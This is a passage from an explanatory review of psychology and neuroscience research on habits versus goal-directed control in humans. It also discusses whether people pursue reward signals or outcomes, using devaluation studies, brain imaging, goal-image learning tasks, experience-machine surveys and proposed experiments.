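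This is good evidence that practice builds a link between a stimulus and a response. But Hardwick's group changed which response was correct and didn't devalue anything, so the old response might have disappeared if people had stopped wanting what it earned. An experiment by Luque and colleagues, which Molinero and colleagues also describe, is closer to the rat studies because it did devalue an outcome. After three days of training, people usually chose correctly. However, when they had half a second or less to respond, the change in value slowed them down more if they had practised the response more. Extra practice didn't have this effect when they had four seconds.

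*Slips-of-action* tasks, such as the coin experiment by de Wit and colleagues, also put people under pressure. After a "stock market crash" had made some coins worthless, pictures appeared for one second each, and people had to press only for the coins that still had value. Pressing for a worthless coin counted as a slip. People made about as many slips for pictures they had seen 160 times as for pictures they had seen 32 times.

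One reason may be that people only had to hold back a response in this task, whereas in Hardwick's they had to replace it with another. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite evidence that, with practice, which response people make becomes habitual more readily than whether they respond at all. This could also explain the results of the contingency test and the snack experiments, where people only had to stop pressing.

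A slip can come from a strong habit or from weak goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues cite a study of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder in which task performance was related to how well participants knew what each response produced, but not to how well they knew which response went with each picture. This suggests that the patients had trouble using goals rather than unusually strong habits.

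### Brain activity and the two kinds of control

Brain imaging might distinguish these two causes of a slip, if habit and goal-directed control depend on different regions. In a 2026 preprint, *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, Johri, Kluen and colleagues scanned 144 healthy people and 55 psychiatric patients. Participants learned to swipe left or right on a trackball to collect gold or silver coins. The experimenters then announced that the piggy bank for one kind of coin was full, so collecting more of that kind had no value. In the final test, people could swipe either way for 90 seconds without seeing what they earned. Some swiped almost only for the coin that still had value, while others swiped about equally in both directions.

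The researchers trained a computer program to predict whether people would be habitual or goal-directed, using the pattern of activity in the left posterior putamen during their training, before the devaluation. Its predictions were right about 63 per cent of the time among the first 108 people, compared with about half the time for guessing. The researchers then tested the program on new people, in pairs of one habitual and one goal-directed person. It correctly identified which was which about 67 per cent of the time in 36 healthy people and 74 per cent of the time in the patients.

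These people had trained for 20 minutes at most, so if the label "habitual" is right, some people form habits very quickly. To check that everyone understood the devaluation, Johri and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't mostly pick the valuable coins when the coins were in plain view. But people who knew less about which swipe earned which coin were more likely to count as habitual. Someone who has forgotten which swipe earns gold will swipe both ways even if they want only gold. When the researchers adjusted for task-related and personal differences, the prediction from the putamen became slightly weaker but remained better than chance.

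Goal-directed control should require the brain to represent an outcome before it arrives, and other researchers have looked for this activity. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* (Stein, Ruge and colleagues, 2025), 59 people learned to pull the left or right lever of a virtual slot machine. Depending on the shape on the machine, the correct lever produced a casino chip showing either a house or a face. Activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, differed according to which chip a person expected. In part of this region, the clearer this difference was, the better people adjusted when one kind of chip became worthless. The researchers call this finding preliminary.

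To avoid a worthless chip, people had to pull the other lever. They made errors on about 10 per cent of these trials, compared with 7 per cent when the chip still had value. Their correct responses also took about 46 milliseconds longer. Stein and colleagues suggest that people may have been suppressing a habit, but working out the reversed answer would also take time. Everyone also had the same amount of training.

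### Whether people suppress cue-driven responses

If people overrule their habits, brain regions involved in control should become more active as they do. Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, tested this in 41 people with a version of the transfer test that Millard and colleagues used with rats. People learned which shapes went with which fictional currencies, and separately learned which button earned each currency. When a shape later appeared, they pressed the button for the matching currency more often, although they had never practised that response to the shape.

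The experimenters then announced that one currency was worthless. Its shape no longer reliably increased pressing, but the other shapes still did. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, people filled up on popcorn or Smarties, and the cue for that snack still made them work for it. The difference may again be that the snack had not lost all its value. In another earlier study, people who had learned that a lemonade tasted bad stopped responding to its cue only if they expected to drink it straight after the test.

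The worthless currency's shape reduced activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which Eder and colleagues think determines when control is worth the effort. They had predicted an increase. Activity also fell in the putamen and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to assess value. So people may not have had to suppress an urge to press, because the shape no longer produced one. However, these responses came from learned associations rather than long repetition, so a well-practised habit might still need suppressing.

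### Why people seem to differ from rats

Three days of training may be too little to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form an everyday habit, ranging from 18 to 254 days. In their own snack experiment with 64 people, the longer training involved thousands of key presses, but a reward became available only about every ten seconds, so each key could have produced only about 170 rewards. Bouton's rats could form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses.

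But the students in Molinero's experiments earned roughly 1,500 rewards by pressing for the well-practised shape, and they still adjusted. Their rewards depended on the number of presses, though, and such schedules tend to keep rats goal-directed. A fairer comparison would combine an interval schedule with much longer training, perhaps through a phone app that people use daily at home for a month. More practice might not be enough, since Molinero and colleagues cite evidence that habits are hardly more visible after several weeks of training than after a few days.

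Instructions may also matter. In both snack experiments by de Wit and colleagues, the experimenters reminded people every day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more food. In Tricomi's experiment, people heard this only on the first day. That was the day of the test for the group with one day of training, but two days before the test for the other group. The difference Tricomi found between the groups could therefore come from how recently people had heard the instruction. Instructions can't prevent every sign of habit, since Hardwick's and Luque's groups told people what had changed and still found some.

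Overtraining failed to produce habits even when people worked for real snacks or to avoid real shocks. Token outcomes such as coins may encourage people to treat the task as a puzzle, but this can't be the main explanation for the failure.

Most of these experiments also gave people at least two responses and two outcomes. Rats trained this way often stay goal-directed too, so some of the apparent difference between species may come from the experimental design. De Wit and colleagues suggest training people on a single response that earns a single outcome while they do another task.

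The most promising explanation, given the results under time pressure, is that the balance between habitual and goal-directed control differs between people and rats. People seem to learn links between stimuli and responses, but about half a second is often enough for them to choose according to their goals instead. Rats may be less able to do this, or have less reason to. Nobody has yet compared the two species on the same task with the same time limits, so this explanation remains a guess.

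### Habits in ordinary life

Some evidence from outside the laboratory looks more like the rat results. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people ate stale popcorn. Those who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more than others when they were in a cinema, but not when they were in a meeting room. A general love of popcorn would have made them eat more in both places, so the cinema itself seems to have prompted the eating, much as the habits of Bouton's rats depended on the box where they had formed. However, the researchers had to rely on people's own reports of their habits and hadn't controlled how those habits developed.

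It is therefore reasonable to believe that people have habits, although no laboratory procedure reliably turns a goal-directed action into a habit through repetition alone. The best experimental evidence comes from responses people make in about half a second. When people in Hardwick's experiment gave an old response that was now wrong, it didn't help them succeed at the task, so training explains it better than pursuit of a reward does. With more time, the same people could usually respond correctly, but we can't tell from this whether they wanted the points, the pleasure of being right or something else.

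## Human studies that separate goals from reward, and what they cannot show

In most experiments on choice, people's task is to pick the option they like best, so brain activity that tracks how rewarding an option is could equally be tracking how well it serves their goal. A few experiments separate reward and goal by asking people to pick something they don't want, or to work for something with no value of its own.

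### Choosing the worst item

In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) asked people to rate consumer goods from 0 to 10 by how much they would like to have them. People then made hypothetical choices among four goods at a time, choosing the item they liked most in one block of trials and the item they liked least in another. Thirty people made 120 choices each with a computer mouse, and 30 people made 144 choices each in a brain scanner.

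Suppose the four items have ratings of 9, 7, 4 and 2. The *overall reward value* of the set is their average, 5.5, whichever task the person is doing. Someone choosing the best item picks the 9, which is about 4.7 above the average of the others. Someone choosing the worst picks the 2, which is about 4.7 below the average of the others, so its *relative reward value* is about −4.7. But the 2 best serves the goal of finding the worst item, so its *relative goal value* is about +4.7.

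Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are attractive, which suggested that the prospect of reward speeds people up. Frömer and colleagues found the same effect when people chose the best product from a set, but attractive sets slowed people by about as much when they chose the worst. The slowing also appeared in people who only ever chose the worst product. In a further study, people received one of the products depending on their choices, and overall reward value still had no effect of its own on speed.

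A simple model explains this pattern. Evidence for each item builds up over time, the items compete, and the first to reach a threshold is chosen. The model reproduces people's choices in both tasks if the evidence is how well each item serves the current goal, but only their choices of the best item if the evidence is how rewarding each item is.

In the scanner, Frömer and colleagues looked at the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers often call the brain's value network. They estimated the effect of each kind of value while holding the others constant:

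| Kind of value | Effect on activity | p |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reward value | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| Relative reward value | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| Overall goal value | 0.16 | 0.015 |
| Relative goal value | 0.22 | 0.001 |

When people had to find the worst item, the network was more active the more clearly one item was the worst. If the network were comparing the items by how rewarding they were, it should have been less active. So its activity during a choice is poor evidence that a person is pursuing reward.

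The network also tracked the overall reward value of the set, even when that value was irrelevant to the task. People's ratings of how much they liked each set also depended on overall reward value, not on the goal. Frömer and colleagues suggest that the brain appraises the items automatically while it chooses by another process. If so, the brain can estimate how much reward is on offer without using that estimate to choose.

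The result doesn't show that people will act against their own reward, because they gave up nothing by naming the worst of four hypothetical products. Doing so may even have been somewhat rewarding. An item that is clearly the worst makes for an easy, confident choice, and Frömer and colleagues point out that ease and confidence feel good. The activity that seemed to follow the goal may partly reflect that feeling.

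Researchers can also separate goals from ordinary value by measuring usefulness. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, 30 people judged how useful each of 120 items would be for starting a fire and for anchoring a boat. Their ratings for the two goals were almost unrelated (r = 0.12), and both were only weakly related to how much money they thought the items were worth (r = −0.06 for fire and 0.17 for the boat). An item can therefore become valuable or worthless to a person as soon as the goal changes, without any new experience of the item. But this alone doesn't explain why the person has the goal.

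### Meaningless pictures as rewards

People can also learn from an outcome that is good only because someone told them it is. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, found that images people had never seen before could replace rewards in a learning task. The images produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that involve dopamine. These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex was more active as people took in which image was the goal.

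Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, measured how well people learn this way. Students saw six pictures, such as vegetables or monuments, and had to learn which of three keys went with each. In some blocks, the correct key earned "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and the correct key produced the goal image. The abstract images changed on every trial in one experiment and stayed the same in another. Guessing would be correct about 33 per cent of the time.

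| Abstract images | People | Accuracy with points | Accuracy with goal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on every trial | 90 | 79% | 65% |
| Stayed the same | 93 | 79% | 76% |

A single instruction let people learn from an otherwise meaningless image, though less well than from points. After each success they had to press a separate key to "collect" the goal image, and they rarely made mistakes, so forgetting which image was the goal cannot alone explain the gap. Remembering a new goal on every trial probably took up some of the working memory they needed for learning, since the gap shrank when the images stayed the same. The images may also have been less appealing, because people said at the end that points had felt more rewarding.

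Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, propose that people get better at goal-dependent learning by *compressing* a goal into a simple rule. At first, people hold each goal image in working memory and compare it with the result of every key press. If the goal images have something in common, people can replace them with a rule such as "purple is good". With practice, the rule moves into long-term memory, and people can apply it without effort.

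In one experiment, 54 people completed blocks of trials with one, two, three or four pairs of goal and nongoal images. Each trial used only one pair, so people never had to remember more than one goal at a time, but they still learned less well in blocks with more pairs. Even with a single pair, they did worse than with points, by 3 to 10 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval).

With more pairs, people also saw each image less often. Molinaro and Collins therefore gave 51 other people eight shapes in each block, four of them goals, and showed each shape equally often. In some blocks, one feature identified every goal, such as being filled. In other blocks, people had to consider shape, colour and filling together. They learned better when one feature was enough, by 3 to 13 percentage points. They also recognised the goals more accurately in those blocks, but in the journal version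 of the paper (2026), the benefit remained after Molinaro and Collins took recognition errors into account.

People who collected their successes faster in one kind of block also tended to learn better in it, as the theory predicts. This is only a correlation, and people who are learning well may be quicker because they expect to succeed. Molinaro and Collins did not observe the compression itself or model how it happens, and all their participants were students working towards goals that someone else had set.

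### Whether the picture is really the goal

The abstract images had no history of reward, so their effect must have come from the goal set by the instruction. This fits Juechems and Summerfield's argument that the brain needs a goal before it can calculate reward. The effect is also hard to explain if reward signals come only from things like food and whatever has been paired with them.

But the students may not have cared about the images. *On the origin of the reward function* makes this point about laboratory tasks in general. A person who follows an instruction may value only what comes with following it, such as feeling capable, escaping boredom, being admired by the experimenter or simply complying. The person would then be pursuing the feeling that success brings, and the goal image would only be a sign of success.

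The same question applies to points. The students received course credit for taking part and apparently could not exchange their points for anything. The experiments therefore compared a new arbitrary goal with a familiar one, rather than a goal with a reward.

Animal research suggests a way to test whether something has become valuable in itself. *On the origin of the reward function* describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a neutral cue came before sugar. The experimenters then paired the sugar with illness. When the rats later had a lever that produced only the cue, they pressed it anyway, so they weren't pressing to get sugar. The paper concludes that the cue had become an end in itself. Another explanation, based on the training hypothesis, is that the cue still triggered a reward signal that strengthened pressing.

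Experimenters could run a similar study with people by making an image a goal for many sessions, then removing every reason to want it. They would announce that the image no longer counted as success, leave the room and let people spend their time as they liked. In Molinaro and Collins's experiment with fixed images, people came to like the goal image more than the nongoal image, so some people might keep seeking it in this one. Most would probably stop, which would suggest that the image had always been just a means to something else.

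Reward can also train people in how they pursue a goal. Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, showed 86 people a field of moving coloured shapes. A symbol told them whether to judge the colour, the shape or the direction of movement. For each person, correct answers under one of these three rules earned 50 cents 85 per cent of the time, and correct answers under the other two earned it 15 per cent of the time. (Only one block, chosen at random, paid out.)

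People were more accurate under the well-paid rule, with odds of a correct answer about 1.19 times as high. After a six-minute break, they did two more blocks of trials, having been told at the start of the session that these would earn nothing. Their odds of a correct answer were still about 1.15 times as high under the rule that had paid well. They knew it no longer paid, so they weren't using it better to get money. Past reward had apparently made them better at carrying it out, as the training hypothesis predicts. But the effect was small, and a symbol told people which rule to use on every trial, so the experiment doesn't show that reward changed which goals they would choose for themselves. If the well-paid rule had become a habit, people might also have been worse at switching to the other rules, but they weren't.

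### Surveys about the experience machine

All these tasks involve goals that matter little to the participants. Philosophers have instead asked people to imagine a choice that would affect their whole lives, such as whether to enter Nozick's experience machine. If pleasure were people's only ultimate goal, they should want to enter. People usually refuse, so Nozick concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

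Entering the machine also means giving up one's present life, and people tend to prefer what they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether this bias could explain the refusals by reversing the story. He asked 72 American students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. He told some nothing about their real lives, some that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were rich artists living in Monaco.

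Most of the "prisoners" wanted to stay, and only about half of the students in each of the other groups wanted to leave. If people valued contact with reality above all, nearly everyone would have wanted to leave. Many people who would refuse to enter a machine would apparently also refuse to leave one, so a refusal to enter is weak evidence that they value reality itself.

The answers don't support pleasure as the only goal either. Someone who wanted only pleasure should have been keen to become a rich artist in Monaco, unless they doubted it would make them happier. But about half of that group chose to stay where they were.

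Staying in the machine might also be rational. *Experience machine experiments* describes Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships. A student who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows, or thought she knew. Her wish to stay counts against pleasure as the goal if it comes from love for these people, but supports it if she wants the enjoyable experience of being with them, which a machine could reproduce.

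In a 2014 study, Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of the status quo by asking people to advise a stranger who had already spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Most people turned down Nozick's original machine, but opinion about the stranger was divided fairly evenly. Advising a stranger removes people's attachment to their own lives, but it may also change what they are judging, because they may want a stranger to be happy and still want something else for themselves.

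Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) replaced the experience machine with a pill. More people were willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the machine, and even more would take a pill that improved how well they functioned. So part of the reluctance seems to be about the machine itself, which cuts people off from the world, as a pill need not. The preference for the functioning pill might mean that people want to do things and not just feel good, but people who function better can also expect to enjoy life more.

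De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk. A real machine could break down or fall into the wrong hands, and telling people it is perfectly reliable may not stop them worrying. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But those users can log out whenever they like, and the people they meet there are real.

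The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses other ways in which people may fail to imagine the choice properly, such as worrying about moral duties to the people they would leave behind. It also considers the objection that the judgements of trained philosophers deserve more weight than those of students. Training might help someone set aside irrelevant details and judge what is valuable. But philosophers' answers are less useful for finding out what people want, because their preferences may not be typical.

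The surveys therefore weaken Nozick's argument without establishing the opposite view. They are also about pleasure and other experiences, not the brain's reward signal. The researchers didn't ask people whether they would accept a burst of dopamine activity that they couldn't feel, and probably few would want one.

### Why any choice can look like a choice of reward

Suppose a woman gives up a holiday to look after a sick friend. We could say that she wanted her friend to recover, or that she expected caring for her to be more rewarding than the holiday. Both explanations fit, and if she had gone on holiday instead, we could have explained that choice in the same two ways.

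The difficulty is general. Let u(o) be how strongly a person favours an outcome o, so that they always choose the outcome with the highest u. Now define the predicted reward of each outcome as

r(o) = u(o)

The person then always chooses the outcome with the highest predicted reward. This is true of every consistent chooser, including one who never thinks about reward, so we can't infer from it what the person wants. Observing more choices won't help, because each one only adds another value that u and r share. This makes it hard to test the reply that people do pursue reward, but do it badly because they plan badly.

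Conversely, someone who takes a drug for the feeling could be redescribed as pursuing an outcome, if "having that feeling" counts as one. The outcome hypothesis is a real claim only if outcomes are things outside the brain, such as food, money or a friend's recovery.

To avoid this problem, researchers have to measure reward without relying on choices, then change it while keeping the outcome the same. If r is the size of a signal in the brain, halving the signal halves r but leaves the friend's recovery just as complete. This gives a person less reason to help if they aim at the signal, but not if they aim at the recovery.

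Experiments that use money or points can't separate goals from reward. People want money for what it buys, and they might want those things for the pleasure they bring. When people stop working for a coin that has lost its value, as in many laboratory tests of habit, they show that they know what the coin was for. The test doesn't show whether they wanted the things it could buy for their own sake or for the pleasure.

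### What researchers can measure in people

Measuring the reward signal in a healthy person is difficult. A burst of dopamine activity lasts a fraction of a second, but functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by about five seconds. Many things besides dopamine can change blood oxygen in the striatum. In Frömer and colleagues' study, the scanner took a picture every 2.5 seconds and divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing many neurons. Frömer and colleagues warn that individual neurons might represent value differently from the blood signal.

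The same activity in the striatum can also mean different things in different people. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, distinguished people who work out a value for each option from people who compare options one feature at a time. Someone choosing between two jobs might give each job an overall score, or might compare the salaries and then the hours. Striatal activity followed whichever method best explained the person's choices. A researcher who assumes that everyone scores whole options could therefore misread what the activity represents.

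Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for its receptors. It comes closer to measuring dopamine release, but it averages over many minutes and can't show what happened just before a particular choice. Electrodes can follow dopamine from moment to moment, but surgeons place them only in patients who need brain surgery anyway. There are few such patients, the recordings are short, and many have Parkinson's disease, which kills dopamine neurons.

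People's stated choices are easier to collect, but they may not match what people would do. Someone who says in a survey that they would never enter the experience machine has nothing at stake. They may want to seem serious or loyal, or may not know what they would choose, and no one can build a real machine to check.

The most helpful experiments are often unethical. Producing a strong reward signal in a healthy volunteer would require brain surgery and risk compulsive self-stimulation, as in the woman with the thalamic electrode. Blocking the signal completely would also be dangerous, because dopamine is needed for normal movement as well as motivation. Researchers might still run weaker versions of the three tests below, or the full versions if safer methods appear.

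### A choice between the outcome and the signal

A hypothetical device could safely produce or block a person's reward signal for a few minutes. An experimenter offers the person two options and explains both fully. In the first, a payment relieves a stranger's pain, but the device blocks the reward signal that the good news would normally produce. In the second, the device produces the signal and the stranger gets nothing. The person chooses once, before trying either option.

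The outcome hypothesis predicts that someone who cares about the stranger will choose the payment, while the reward-as-goal hypothesis predicts that they will choose the signal. The training hypothesis makes no clear prediction about this first choice, because neither option has yet been reinforced. If people could choose repeatedly, it predicts that they would drift towards the signal.

The experimenter could vary the payment from one cent to thousands of dollars and find the point at which each person switches, which would be more useful than a single yes or no. It would be worth testing several outcomes, because people might give up a snack for the signal but not a stranger's relief.

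The surveys on the experience machine suggest that people might avoid the signal because they fear the device, or choose the payment to look generous. The choice should therefore be private, with neither option as the default. The experimenter could also use the device for the same length of time in both options, as in the example above, so that fear of it would deter people equally from both.

Describing the signal is harder, because few people have any opinion about dopamine activity. The experimenter would probably describe how it feels, and the test would then be about pleasure. To test the signal itself, the device would have to produce the signal without any pleasure, and people would have to know this. If someone still chose the device, the choice would be hard to explain unless reward itself was their goal.

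Someone who thinks reward is the goal could still argue that a person who chooses the payment may have done so because imagining the stranger's relief felt good at that moment, and they preferred that feeling to the later signal. But this changes the hypothesis. A person who picks whichever future seems best at the moment of choice is like the parent who fetches the medicine for the sick child. Present feelings help to decide what the person does, but the person isn't trying to get any future reward.

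### Changing the signal and watching when plans change

The timing of a change in behaviour can also be informative. In the incentive learning experiments that Burton and Balleine describe, rats changed their actions only after they had consumed the outcome in their new state. The same method could be used to study a change in the reward signal. People are better subjects for this than rats because an experimenter can tell them about the change in advance.

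Suppose people learn that one button earns a donation to a children's hospital and another earns a donation to an animal shelter. They then hear that a treatment tomorrow will remove the reward signal they normally get from helping the hospital, but not the one they get from helping the shelter. They choose today which donation to make tomorrow. Later they experience a hospital donation under the treatment, without pressing the hospital button, and choose again. Finally, they press that button many times under the treatment.

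| When people turn away from the hospital | What this would support |
|---|---|
| As soon as they hear about the treatment | Reward as the goal |
| After they experience a donation under the treatment | A goal whose value depends on the feeling it has produced, as in Burton and Balleine's account |
| Only after they repeat the action under the treatment | Training |
| Never | The outcome as the goal, with a value that doesn't depend on the signal |

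The test would lose most of its power without the explanation in advance, because a person who wants the signal but doesn't know it has gone would carry on as before, just like a person who wants to help the hospital. The experiment in which rats received naloxone in the amygdala had this problem.

Participants must also believe the explanation. Someone who wants the signal but doubts that the treatment will work would change their behavior only after experiencing its effect, and so would look like someone whose goal had lost its value. The experimenter should ask people beforehand how they expect the donation to feel, and count only those who expect to feel nothing as having had a chance to change early.

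No treatment can yet remove the signal for one outcome and spare another. Prescription drugs that block opioid or dopamine receptors affect many outcomes at once and can make people tired, restless or less attentive. They can also change how people choose. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek found that a dopamine-blocking drug counteracted people's usual method of comparing options. Asking people to choose before they take the drug avoids this problem only for the first choice.

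Food would be a poor outcome for this test. Most people want a snack partly because it tastes good, so they could reasonably lose interest in one that gave no pleasure, even if they didn't care about pleasure in more important matters. Donations are better because the benefit goes to someone else, but people may change their plans because they think giving without any warm feeling is wrong or insincere.

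### Looking for a representation of the signal itself

A person who plans to get the reward signal must represent it as something their actions can produce. Researchers could look for brain activity that appears whenever a person expects the signal, whether from food, music or money. But a person who wants the food or the music itself must also compare them somehow, and using a common scale of value would produce activity that looks much the same.

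To tell these hypotheses apart, the experimenter could again announce a change in the signal, this time that a piece of music will play as usual but no longer bring a reward signal. Activity that represents the expected signal should fall before people next hear the music. If people also stop choosing the music, and the size of the fall predicts who stops, that supports the reward-as-goal hypothesis. The outcome hypothesis is consistent with the fall but predicts that people who want the music for itself will keep choosing it. The training hypothesis predicts that choices won't change until people have listened several more times.

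A new route to the signal would make the test stronger. Suppose the person learns that pressing certain buttons in sequence will produce the signal, but has never tried that sequence. If the activity appears as they consider the sequence, and they then choose it over the outcomes they usually prefer, neither habit nor interest in those outcomes can easily explain the choice.

Finding this activity would not show that people plan for the signal, because the brain can represent something without using it to choose. In Frömer and colleagues' experiment, activity in the value network tracked the overall reward on offer, but the overall reward had no effect of its own on how fast people chose. An experimenter would have to disrupt the activity and see whether people stopped planning for the signal while still planning normally for food and music. Nobody can disrupt activity this precisely in the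 human brain.

People can learn to control activity in parts of their own reward system. In *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation*, participants lay in a scanner and tried to raise activity in a midbrain region that contains dopamine neurons. A smiley face on a screen moved up or down with that activity, while a control group saw it move in the opposite direction. Because people can knowingly act on this signal, the method looks like a natural starting point for the test.

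It has two serious problems. First, the experimenters told people that controlling the region was their goal, and, as the experiments with abstract images show, an instruction can make almost anything a goal for an hour. Second, success is itself rewarding. *Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback signal* found that activity in the striatum reflects how well people are doing at such a task, even though the participants were trying to control other parts of the brain, using methods such as inner speech or mental arithmetic. Someone who seems to be pursuing midbrain activity may therefore just want the face to go up.

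An experimenter could deal with both problems by waiting until people had learned to control the activity, then switching off the screen and telling them the task was over. If they kept raising the activity when they were free to do anything else, they might want it for its own sake. But the people in the midbrain experiment raised it by imagining good food, time with friends or a favourite hobby, so anyone who carried on afterwards might only be enjoying those thoughts.
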